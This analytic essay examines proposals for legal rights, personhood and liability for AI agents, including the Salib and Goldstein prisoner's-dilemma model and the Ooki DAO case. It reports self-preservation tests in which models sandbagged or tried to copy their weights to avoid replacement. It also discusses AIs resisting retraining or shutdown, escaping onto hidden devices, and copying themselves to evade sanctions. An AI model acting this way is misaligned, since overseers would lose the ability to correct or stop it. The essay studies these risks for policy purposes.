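They object to giving AI the status of a company because people would lose control over it. Hoel (2026) summarizes the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* and writes that rights inherently mean a loss of control because their purpose is freedom from control. He expects AI systems to use any rights they receive to argue for more. He also thinks companies could be a shortcut to rights. Delaware is exploring a type of company that a single AI agent would run, and American companies already have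 many rights, including the right to spend money on elections.

The objection is weaker against shutdown than against other uses of rights. People have extensive rights, but states still quarantine and imprison them. A company's right to spend money on elections does not stop a registry from dissolving it. But controlling an AI system also involves inspecting it and retraining it to have different values. Developers routinely do both to AI models, while a state may not normally do either to a healthy adult's mind. Alexander and Simon show how a state could suspend an AI person that seems dangerous, but they say much less about how developers could keep testing and changing one that seems safe.

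Hoel's prediction that AI systems would turn small rights into large ones is harder to assess. AI systems seeking more rights would have some political support. A Sentience Institute poll found that almost four in ten American adults would support legal rights for a sentient AI, according to LiFO. Alexander and Simon's scheme depends on a narrow right staying narrow, and if Hoel is correct, a legislature could not rely on that.

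Hoel and Aguirre recommend that people keep control of AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court. Human control would address the shutdown problem most directly, because a court could order someone to shut the system down. They also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" AI, meaning networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, which would remove the moral case for natural-type personhood.

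*Anima, Bicameral* doubts that anyone knows how to build such networks. One approach would be to remove the parts of a model that resemble structures linked to consciousness in humans. But when one such part is removed from Anthropic's Claude, it loses its ability to reason across several steps, and models tend to rebuild removed concepts elsewhere.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both reject natural-type personhood for current systems, and Alexander and Simon accept that a ban on building systems advanced enough to qualify may be the best plan. They ask what the law should do if somebody builds one anyway. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations would make that less likely, but would help less with a system whose maker ignored them and has since disappeared.

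### Delays and lawyers

A right to a hearing before suspension could defeat the purpose of suspending an agent. Suppose a judge in B orders the authorities to wait five days before they suspend an agent that starts ten copies of itself a day. If the hosts also have to leave the existing copies alone, the agent will have 50 more by the end of the delay.

A legislature could let courts end a suspension without letting them postpone it. Similarly, American taxpayers usually cannot ask a court to block the collection of a tax and must pay first, then sue for a refund. This approach suits suspension because a court can order a restart, as it can order a refund. If the agent's right came from a constitution, a judge might still hold that the legislature could not take away the courts' power to order a delay, although *Mathews* suggests that a prompt hearing after the suspension would often be enough.

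Bengio's argument is more persuasive for an ownerless AI than for an owned one. A company that owns an AI can already go to court to protect its property, so giving the AI rights would add a second claimant to a dispute that could happen anyway. When nobody owns the AI, only its hosts and perhaps its customers have much reason to object to a shutdown, so giving it rights would add an opponent to a shutdown that otherwise has almost none. Alexander and Simon's claim that rights would not make shutdown less feasible is therefore hardest to accept for ownerless systems.

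An agent with money could also oppose a shutdown much more actively than a river or a temple could. *I Think, Therefore I Am*, a blog post that paraphrases Harari, points out that AI agents can make decisions, which rivers and Hindu gods cannot, and may soon be able to file lawsuits. An agent that expected to be suspended could hire lawyers in several countries in advance. Each court might need only a few days to consider its request, but the agent could use those days to move.

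Legal fees could also reduce what is left for victims. In *Luis v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not freeze money that a criminal defendant needed to pay her lawyers if the money had no link to the crime. If B gave an AI person the same protection, the example agent might pay for its defence with coins that its customers hoped to recover. B could limit this by paying for a public defender in suspension hearings and letting a court cap any private fees.

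Companies already use rights to defend their AI products. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by a mother whose 14-year-old son took his own life after talking to its chatbot for months. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge did not accept this argument in a May 2025 ruling. OpenAI has also pleaded free speech in its answer to a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old. A law that denies personhood to AI would leave these arguments available, because the rights belong to companies and their users.

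### A thousand identical copies

If the agent had a thousand identical copies, the effect of a right to exist would depend on how the law counted them. If the law treated them all as one person, one hearing would be enough, and officials could delete 999 copies without ending that person's existence. If it treated each copy as a person, a board that spent half a day on each case would need 500 working days, or about two years.

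The board could shorten this by hearing a test case, since the copies share the same weights and probably the same fault. But copies change as they gather different memories, as Adam and Eve did on Spore.fun within about two weeks. A retraining plan that worked for one copy might not work for another.

Schwitzgebel warns in *Debatable AI Persons* that the interests of thousands of AI persons might outweigh those of hundreds of humans. An agent could then strengthen its legal position by copying itself. The problem is worse for deletion, where a court might have to weigh a thousand AI lives against a risk to a few people. It is minor for suspension, because the harm to each copy is small and reversible.

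Both papers give reasons to deny natural-type personhood to a group of interchangeable copies. Hoel and Aguirre would reject it because a swarm has no single enduring subject. Alexander and Simon think persistent identity would be easier to establish for a robot that does all its thinking on its own hardware and cannot be backed up. Such a robot would also be much easier to stop than an agent on rented servers, since officials would have only one machine to find. The systems that spread most easily may therefore have the weakest claim to the right that worries Bengio.

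### A suspension that never ends

Alexander and Simon accept that permanent suspension amounts to deletion. They would require regular reviews, at which the government might have to show that no new method could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. They also suggest the government could have to spend a certain amount each year on research into releasing suspended systems.

American courts have faced a similar problem with people. Indiana charged Theon Jackson, a deaf man with a severe mental disability, with two robberies totaling nine dollars. He was unlikely ever to be fit for trial, so the state could have held him for life without one. In *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that a state may hold such a person only for as long as it reasonably needs to find out whether he will become fit. If he will not, the state must begin the ordinary process for psychiatric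 commitment or release him.

A similar rule for AI would eventually force B to choose between releasing a system that nobody knows how to make safe and admitting that it will never restart it. Most governments would probably avoid the choice by holding reviews that always decide to keep the system off. This would keep people fairly safe, but the AI's right to exist would mean little in practice.

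A stored system also remains a risk, because somebody could steal the weights and run them. A 1 per cent chance of theft each year would add up to about 18 per cent over 20 years. A secure archive would be adequate for an agent whose service failed, but if a system could help someone make a biological weapon, a court might reasonably decide that only deletion protects the public. Alexander and Simon doubt that a predicted risk alone would clearly justify deletion, but in this case their approach would require people to accept a danger they could have removed.

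### Permission without the means to act

A court order to suspend the example agent would be useful because the hosts in B can carry it out. It would be much less useful against an escaped model running on thousands of household devices without their owners' knowledge. Alexander and Simon's scheme assumes that the monitoring AI can observe and disable each AI person, and that the government knows who represents each one. An agent that never registered would be outside the scheme.

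Preserving the system's state could also be harder than deleting it. The simplest way to remove a model from a doorbell camera is to reset the camera, which destroys that copy. If the law protected every copy, a homeowner who did this might have unlawfully destroyed a legal person. A workable law would have to let people delete copies they cannot practically suspend, perhaps after the authorities had saved one copy. That exception fits the rule of using the least restrictive measure that works.

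Refusing to grant rights would let B delete copies without a hearing, but B would still have to find the copies and reach the machines that run them.

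## Whether rights would give an AI reason to cooperate

Governments would not have to hunt for hidden copies of an AI system that had good reason to stay in the open and obey the law. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that a few legal rights could give an AI that reason. They want legislatures to grant these rights to make people safer, and do not claim that AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

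Their argument, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026, is about AIs that have goals conflicting with people's, can predict what people will do, and have moderate power. An AI with moderate power has some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would risk a lot by trying. People can switch off a weaker AI, and a much stronger one would not need to bargain.

### Why each side attacks first

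The law treats an AI as property. If its goals are somewhat wrong, its owner is better off replacing or retraining it, and the police and courts would back the owner. The AI cannot achieve its goals once it is replaced or retrained, so it has a reason to resist.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

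| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs in this example are invented, and only their order matters. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

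The result depends on assuming that a side gains more from a surprise attack than from peace. If a successful attack were worth only 2,500, each side would prefer to leave a peaceful opponent alone and would attack only out of mistrust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model is better evidence about how to handle a bad case than about how likely one is.

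Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right to life is not enough

If the law forbade people to delete an AI or change its goals but let its owners make it work all the time, the AI in Salib and Goldstein's example would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting. Its owners would still exploit it, because that would bring them 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left it alone.

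This peace is fragile because the right transfers value from humans to the AI. The transfer has to be more than 1,000, or the AI will fight. It also has to leave humans with more than 3,000. Otherwise they will stop exploiting the AI, and the AI could then gain by attacking them. Both conditions can hold when a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999, because a transfer of just over 1,000 would then leave humans with less than 2,999.

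The AI would also have trouble believing the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it. If AIs were growing stronger, humans would have another reason to strike while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein cite the First World War as a conflict arguably caused by fear of a rival's growing strength.

### What contracts, property and lawsuits add

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but if one side destroyed the other, the victims could not sue. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

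Contract rights matter because each side can otherwise gain by cheating. In Salib and Goldstein's example of a single sale, the buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3 if both perform. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. If a court can order the buyer to pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so the buyer does better by paying.

The AI also needs property rights, because it gains nothing from a sale if its owner can take the proceeds. It needs the right to sue for harm, because a customer could otherwise threaten to destroy it unless it worked for free. The right to sue would protect the AI's existence to some extent, so Salib and Goldstein's objection applies only to a right to life without trade to support it. Companies already have all three rights.

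Trade makes both sides richer, so humans would lose something by withdrawing the rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites this argument when it suggests that such rights could help humans and AIs make promises that each side believes. Alexander and colleagues claim more generally that AIs have more reason to work within a legal system the more it takes their wants into account.

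Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. *Against Coercion* argues that an AI should have a right to modify itself, because AIs that cannot apply human values to themselves will only pretend to share them. Salib and Goldstein's position is safer, since an AI that suddenly became much more capable might no longer need to trade with humans.

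### The repeated game

One sale brings each side 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000. But the two sides can repeat a sale, and an attack ends their dealings permanently. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001. This assumes a sale ten years from now is worth as much as one today.

The usual way to allow for impatience is to give the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. Let R be what a party gets from honest trade in each round, T what it gets from betraying the other side once, and P what it gets in each round of the conflict that follows. Trade holds if

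R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For example, suppose no court will enforce a sale, and T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Then δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, so honest trade is worthwhile if each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

A final attack is much harder to deter. Here T is 5,000, R is 3 and P is 0, because the attacker collects everything at once. The required weight is 4,997/5,000, or about 0.9994 per round. If the two sides trade once a day, a party would attack if it valued next year's gains at less than about 80 per cent of this year's. With ten trades a day, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent. Frequent or valuable trade therefore makes an attack much easier to deter.

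The weight must also reflect the chance that trade ends for another reason, such as a newer model taking the AI's customers. Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if δ is 0.999, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds would make trade better than attacking.

Salib and Goldstein's model gives an attacker the same total payoff however much it earned before attacking. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier profits, so it would weigh the gains from attacking only against the profits from future trade. An AI that knew its last contract was about to end would have little to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation requires a game with no fixed end.

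### Lasting goals and a believable promise

The AI must have goals that last through thousands of trades. Salib and Goldstein cite self-preservation tests like those that worry Bengio. In these tests, some models made deliberate mistakes or tried to copy their weights elsewhere when they learned that systems with different goals would replace them. This shows that a model can defend a goal during one task, but the repeated game requires much more. An AI that only wants to finish a job by Friday gains nothing from trading next year. Hu and Fangting warn that an abandoned agent's goals may also drift.

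Even if trade pays better than attack, an AI that trades while humans attack gets nothing. It therefore has to estimate the probability *q* that humans will keep the peace. If V is the value of all future trade, the AI should trade when

V*q* ≥ 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*).

If V is 5,001, the AI has to be about 99.9 per cent sure that humans will not attack to have reason to cooperate. If V is 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein expect cooperation because they think the gains from trade would be enormous. If those gains were only slightly larger than the gains from attacking, the rights would do little to remove the danger.

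Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people could still dominate the AIs. Humans would then be giving up something valuable, which would make their promise to respect those rights easier to believe. One objection is that early rights might be hard to take back. They reply that if some AIs tried to overpower humanity, people would unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would probably not stop people from acting on this.

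This reply weakens the promise. An AI could accept losing its rights if it attacked someone, but it would have less reason to cooperate if a frightened public might take them away because of what another AI had done. This problem doesn't appear in the model because the model treats all AIs as one player.

The same problem affects property, because a legislature could take an AI's savings. Salib and Goldstein point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that they stop trading, even though those companies cannot vote. But a footnote in their article gives a counterexample, which shows that part of a state can profit from breaking a promise that benefits the state as a whole. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, although this damaged the country's trade, and the king could do little to stop it.

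### Whether trade survives growing power

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and none of this evidence involves a party that, like an AI, can copy itself or work without sleep.

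Salib and Goldstein use the theory of comparative advantage to argue that AIs could still gain from trading with people, even if they need less from people as they improve. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for more valuable work.

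Whether rights would give an AI reason to cooperate depends on which resources it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. If energy limits the AI, keeping people alive uses up the resource it values most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the energy and let people starve. Even when trade remains possible, comparative advantage guarantees only that some price benefits both sides, not that people could live on what they would earn at that price.

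An AI also has less reason to trade if it could easily win a war. In another of their examples, war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 per cent from war, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would expect 72 per cent from war and humans would expect 8 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but humans might have to accept a share only slightly above 8 per cent.

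### Money, weapons and lawful influence

The most obvious objection is that an AI with property rights could buy weapons or more computing power until it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. They accept that a delay could make things worse if the AI used it to become unbeatable.

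This reply depends on the assumption that humans and AIs without rights face a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI might have remained peaceful without rights, giving it money could create a new danger.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. Regulators could also require it to record how it used its computing power and to give them copies of its weights. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had helped the AI towards escaping control, because a breach might do no immediate harm. They also want people to invest in defences. An off switch that worked only some of the time could deter an attack, and so could a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

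A blog essay, *AI, Strategic Misalignment, and Paths to Legal Autonomy*, shares Hoel's worry that an AI would use each new legal right to argue for the next one. As a legal person, it could form companies, invest and lobby legislators. The essay presents this path as plausible but does not predict it. Salib and Goldstein's game leaves out this danger because an AI in the game can only trade or attack. An AI that gained influence slowly could continue to trade while people lost control. The ban on political spending is meant to prevent this, though an AI could get around it by paying people or companies to lobby in their own names.

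### When nobody owns the AI

The conflict in the model begins when an owner wants to replace or retrain the AI. An ownerless agent does not have this problem, and its hosts have a reason to keep it running as long as it pays them. It may already have some of the practical benefits of property, because nobody else can move the coins in its wallet. It can also ask customers to pay in advance.

Legal rights would therefore benefit such an agent less than an AI that a company owns. They would let it sue a host that took its rent and then cut off its servers, and they might help it open a bank account. In return, courts could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business, if they could reach its money.

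A promise by one state would not bind the others. If country B gave the example agent contract and property rights, B's courts could enforce its server leases, but country C could still block its service or forbid banks to pay it. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this problem because it treats humanity as a single player. If ten states each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping such a promise, the chance that all ten would keep it would be only about 60 per cent. Those odds might be enough for the agent to cooperate if trade was very valuable and no single state could destroy every copy of it, but not if trade was only slightly better than attack.

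A refuge could strengthen or weaken the bargain. Salib and Goldstein observe that traders are better off in a place that enforces contracts vigorously, so a country with reliable courts could give an AI a reason to trade there. A refuge would also give an AI less to fear from a surprise attack. In the case where future trade is worth 5,001, suppose a refuge guaranteed the AI 1,000 even if humans attacked while it was trading. Whatever humans did, trading would then be at least as good for the AI as attacking, so it would no longer have to be 99.9 per cent sure that humans would not attack before choosing to trade.

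This benefit disappears if the refuge also protects AIs that attack. If the AI could expect 2,000 from a conflict because its copies in the refuge would survive, it would again have to be about 99.9 per cent sure. A refuge that wanted to encourage cooperation would have to protect AIs that trade peacefully and help other countries suspend those that do not. A country that sheltered AIs for the income might refuse to help with suspensions.

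Property rights could also remove one of the few reliable ways to stop an ownerless agent: having its hosts switch it off. If the law let the agent own a data centre, there might be no independent host to carry out a court's order. A legislature could let AIs own money but require them to rent computing power from a human-controlled company. This would preserve most of the gains from trade and leave somebody able to stop the agent, but it would not work against an agent that secretly owned its machines through a company.

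The argument gives B little reason to grant rights to the example agent, whose hosts can turn it off. Salib and Goldstein would probably class it as low-power, and they expect rights for such systems to have little effect on catastrophic risk, although granting them early might make later promises easier to believe. Their argument applies better to an escaped model that can copy itself faster than people can remove it. But a model in hiding would have to identify itself to use a court or a bank, and the first government to learn where it was might shut it down.

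## Who pays and who is punished when no person is behind the system

Shutting down the example agent would not return the $10 million its customers lost. They need compensation, which can come from anyone with money, including an insurer that had nothing to do with the failure. Governments also want deterrence, using the threat of a penalty to make someone more careful beforehand. One defendant may not serve both purposes. For example, a founder with no savings may fear prison but be unable to repay the customers.

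### Whom the customers could sue

The customers would probably look first for a developer to sue. That could be the firm that made the agent, which no longer exists, or the company that trained the underlying model, which may still be large and solvent. Qu and colleagues note that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the developers of a chatbot. Customers who only lost money would have a weaker claim, because product liability mainly covers injury and property damage. They also have no contract with the model's developer, and they would have to trace the failure to the model, which becomes harder as an agent changes its methods and copies itself.

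Even if the firm no longer exists, its creditors may be able to recover some of its assets. In Delaware, for instance, they can sometimes recover what shareholders received when the corporation dissolved, but this would not help if it had nothing left to distribute.

A deployer, the person or company that put the agent to work, may be liable in negligence for choosing, instructing or supervising it carelessly. Deployers are often better defendants than developers because they set up the service and took the customers' money. But a deployer may be anonymous, and in the example the deployer was probably the firm that made the agent.

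The hosts in B have money and known addresses, but only a weak connection to the harm. A landlord does not usually pay for the failures of a tenant's business, and many countries give internet hosts further protection. In the European Union, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that a customer stores unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. In the United States, a 1996 law stops courts from treating a host as the publisher of material that another "person or entity" created, but it is unclear whether an ownerless agent counts as either.

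A warning would make the hosts easier to sue. If the customers told the hosts in March that the service was failing, and the hosts kept it running until June, a court might hold them responsible for the later losses. Qu and colleagues would still hold people liable if they materially enable or profit from such an agent, especially if they omit safeguards that the law requires. A very broad version of this rule could make hosts refuse lawful agents too.

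That leaves the agent's own assets. The company in A may hold few of these, with most in the agent's wallet. Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal personality that would let people sue such an agent, and let courts fine it and make it carry insurance or post a bond. Courts would still not have the key to its wallet. Qu and colleagues also warn that full personhood could shield the people who release the agent.

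If a DAO ran the agent, the customers could also try suing its token holders. An American regulator tested part of that approach in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*.

### The case against Ooki DAO

The regulator was the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets. Its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* describes how Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, a company whose smart contracts let anyone bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. American law allows such trades with the general public only on registered exchanges. bZeroX had not registered, and it advertised that it did not check customers' identities. It also held administrator keys that let it change the code, pause trading and direct the funds.

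In August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Kistner told users that when regulators asked the company to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". In September 2022 he, Bean and the company agreed to pay the CFTC $250,000, without admitting or denying its findings. Because the two men had voted with their tokens, the CFTC also held them personally liable for the DAO's violations, as partners are for a firm's debts.

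The CFTC then sued the DAO itself, which had no officers, registered agent or address. Judge William Orrick let the CFTC serve the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and post a notice in its online forum. The DeFi Education Fund and three other groups objected that these methods might not reach the token holders who voted. In December 2022, after learning that the CFTC knew who two of the token holders were, Orrick ordered the agency to serve those two as well.

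He then upheld the service. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022), he relied on an earlier decision that had allowed service by email on a business that people could contact only by email. He also pointed out that the papers had prompted a lot of discussion in the forum, so the DAO's members clearly knew about the lawsuit.

Nobody came to court to defend Ooki DAO. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who did might have become personally liable as a member. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* adds that no single token holder had a reason to pay for a defence that would benefit all of them. Orrick called the absence a strategic decision, but it may have happened simply because the DAO had thousands of members and no one in charge.

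On 8 June 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the CFTC by default. The statute applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who pursue a common purpose without a charter. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and banned the DAO from trading.

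Judge Orrick also ordered the DAO to take down its website. The *Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) extends that duty to any American web host or domain registrar that learns of the order. Orrick thought that closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

The judgment did little for compensation, because the penalty was payable to the government and the ruling did not make any individual member pay it. Kramer Levin cites an unverified figure of more than $3 million in the DAO's treasury, several times the penalty, but the people who held the keys were probably outside the United States. The website was still online five days after the ruling, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person* (2023). Skilled users could reach the smart contracts without it.

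People who lost money on the same platform sued separately for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let the suit proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners, a ruling that Proskauer also links to the Ooki case. Each partner can owe the whole debt, so a person with $50 of tokens could in theory face a bill for millions. This would help victims who could find a rich token holder, but it would be harsh on that person.

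The Ooki ruling would not cover the example agent, because California defines an unincorporated association as two or more persons who join by mutual consent, and an agent acting alone has no members. The ruling could cover a DAO whose members put an AI agent in charge and kept the power to remove it. Orrick's approach to service is more widely useful, because a court could let a plaintiff serve a lawsuit through the chat window where an agent talks to its customers.

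### A judgment nobody can collect

A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court awards. The American economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986 that victims of such a defendant do not receive everything they are owed, and that the defendant takes too little care to prevent harm because it cannot lose more than it has.

Claudio Zucca's *Personhood for AI Entities*, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, argues that legal personhood for AI would make this problem much worse, because an owner could split a business among many cheaply created entities. A single entity with $10 million in capital could cover the service's $10 million loss, but if that capital were split equally among a hundred entities, the one that owned the service would have only $100,000.

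| | One entity | One of a hundred entities |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in the whole group | $10 million | $10 million |
| Paid to the customers | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Left unpaid | Nothing | $9.9 million |
| Owner's yearly saving from cutting the risk of this loss from 2 to 1 per cent | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The owner has invested the same amount in both cases. But a safety check that cost $20,000 a year and halved the risk would be worth buying only in the first case.

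Making the entities somewhat larger would not help much. If the law forced the owner to merge the hundred into ten with $1 million each, the customers would still lose 90 per cent of their money. Requiring every entity to hold at least $10 million would make splitting expensive, but it would also exclude a small translation service that could never cost anyone more than $5,000.

Zucca would instead add together the liability of all entities under common control, which would make the full $10 million available again. This works if one person owns all hundred entities. If an ownerless agent runs them, a court would have to treat the agent as the common controller, perhaps because one wallet funds them all. Use of the same model would be a poor test of common control, since thousands of unrelated businesses may use it.

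### One defect in every entity

A shared model also weakens insurance. Suppose each of the hundred entities has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and together they start every year with a pool of $50 million. If the failures are independent, the pool pays for one loss in an average year and runs short less than once in 1,800 years.

If all the failures instead came from one defect in the model, the average loss would still be $10 million a year. But it would come as a single $1 billion loss about once a century, and the pool would cover 5 per cent of it.

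Only the developer can fix such a defect in the model itself, yet Zucca argues that developers bear a small fraction of the harm under current rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who could not price the risk they took on.

Lenders who sell loans this way must often keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. If a developer had to keep 5 per cent of the $9.9 million that the customers could not recover, it would pay $495,000. Zucca concludes that a developer would take efficient care only if it bore nearly all of the unpaid loss. If nobody can observe its safety work, it should bear the full harm that its defects cause, including the part that deployers could have paid. This is presumably because deployers cannot reward safety work they cannot see, so the developer's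 whole incentive must come from liability.

Capital rules can fail to account for the same danger. Regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5 per cent of years. If a shared defect had a 0.4 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and nothing else could go wrong, an insurer could meet that standard with no capital. Reducing the chance to 0.1 per cent would save society an average of $3 million a year but would not change the insurer's capital requirement.

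Zucca's argument for making developers liable is convincing for companies that sell access to their models, because they can pass the cost on in their prices. A small laboratory that publishes weights for free has no such income and could itself be unable to pay damages. Zucca would require developers to hold capital to cover these claims, which might stop some from publishing weights.

### Harari and Milei on punishing a machine

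Milei and his deregulation minister presented their plan for non-human corporations in the Financial Times in early June 2026. Newstream's *Filozof Harari se pustil do Mileie. Nelidské korporace mohou přinést zlo, varuje* quotes their argument that AI agents must use independent judgement to be useful, that this creates real risks, and that such companies therefore cannot exist without limited liability. They may be right, but limited liability leaves victims to bear any loss that exceeds the company's assets.

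Harari replied in the same newspaper within days. In the Italian version, *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) expects these companies to exploit legal loopholes and says it will be hard to keep them from breaking the law outright. MDZ's *Un filósofo israelí cuestionó que Javier Milei le dé personalidad jurídica* quotes his main reason: prison deters human executives but not AIs. He added that bankruptcy would be the equivalent of death for an AI chief executive, so it would presumably do anything to avoid it. In an interview with The Economist, which Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei* reported in August, he pointed out that a human chief executive also cares about children and a private life.

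According to Daily Maverick, Milei answered that legal personhood would make AI companies easier to govern, because authorities could monitor, fine, disable, decertify or dissolve them and seize their assets.

Harari is right about prison, but his point about bankruptcy partly supports Milei. If an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, fines should influence it while it has money to lose. Fines stop working when the company is insolvent or close to it. Suppose a company has $100,000 and owes $150,000. A fraud with a 30 per cent chance of bringing in $200,000 could save it, and a fine could only take money it was about to lose anyway. A human director might still refuse for fear of prison.

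Small companies may be impossible to deter with fines even when they are solvent. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance of getting caught, *F* the fine and *A* the company's assets. Ignoring other penalties, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *g*.

If breaking the rule earns $50,000 and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $500,000 to deter it. A company with only $100,000 has an expected loss of at most $10,000, however large the fine is.

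A criminal conviction would usually require proof of intention, as a lawyer quoted in Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros que marcan referentes* points out. American courts usually convict a company by attributing an employee's intention to it, but a company run by AI may have no employees. Legislators could use offences that do not require intention, but the penalty would normally be a fine, with the same limits.

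### Sanctions against a system that can copy itself

Milei's list works best against a company with valuable assets in Argentina and less well against the AI that runs the company, particularly if the AI can start a copy of itself elsewhere.

| Sanction | What it depends on | How copying weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records that regulators can read | An unregistered copy need not keep any |
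| Fine | Assets that a court can reach | The agent can send its money to a copy first |
| Disabling | Hosts that obey the order | Copies on other hosts keep running |
| Loss of certification | Banks and customers that check the register | A copy can apply under another name |
| Seizure of assets | The key, or an issuer that can freeze coins | Copies with separate wallets keep their money |
| Dissolution | A registry | A copy can form a new company |

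Some human directors already escape debts in a similar way, by closing a company and starting another in the same business. Britain restricts their reuse of the old company's name and can ban them from acting as directors. A ban follows a person from one company to the next, but it may be hard to apply to an AI that can change its name, instructions and some of its weights.

Unlike the other penalties, disabling an AI can prevent harm even if the AI does not care about punishment. Fines and seizures deter an AI only if its goals require money.

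Arbel and his co-authors (2026) propose making copies of an AI easier to punish by creating A-corps, companies with human owners and AI managers. Each A-corp would own the computing power its AIs need. An AI managing one would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste the company's resources. Arbel's group expects each company to become a stable entity that responds to liability, even if the AIs inside it change.

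This is a good answer for AIs that need the company's computers and money, since a copy that left would lose access to them. But an agent with its own wallet and rented servers has less reason to join.

Deterring the people who release such systems may be more effective. By its own account, bZeroX collected about $550,000 in fees before it transferred control and had paid about $400,000 of this to auditors, staff and others, so the $250,000 settlement was larger than what remained. A founder who expects such a penalty has a reason not to give up control just to avoid regulation. Qu and colleagues doubt that liability will deter people who release agents out of ideology or malice, especially if they can do so cheaply and anonymously.

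### Remedies that outlast the developer

Governments could require somebody to provide money before anything goes wrong. The main proposals differ most in what happens after the developer has disappeared.

| Remedy | Who pays the victims | Effect on care | If the developer no longer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer, up to the policy limit | Good if the insurer checks safeguards and adjusts the price | Works until the cover expires |
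| Minimum capital | The entity, from money set aside | Weak if owners can split the entity | Works if somebody else holds the money |
| Strict liability of the model's developer | The developer, without proof of fault | Strong for shared defects | Fails unless it left insurance or capital |
| A named human | That person, from personal savings | Strong if the person can control the system | Works while the person is alive and traceable |
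| An industry fund | All contributing companies | Weak unless riskier companies pay more | Works |

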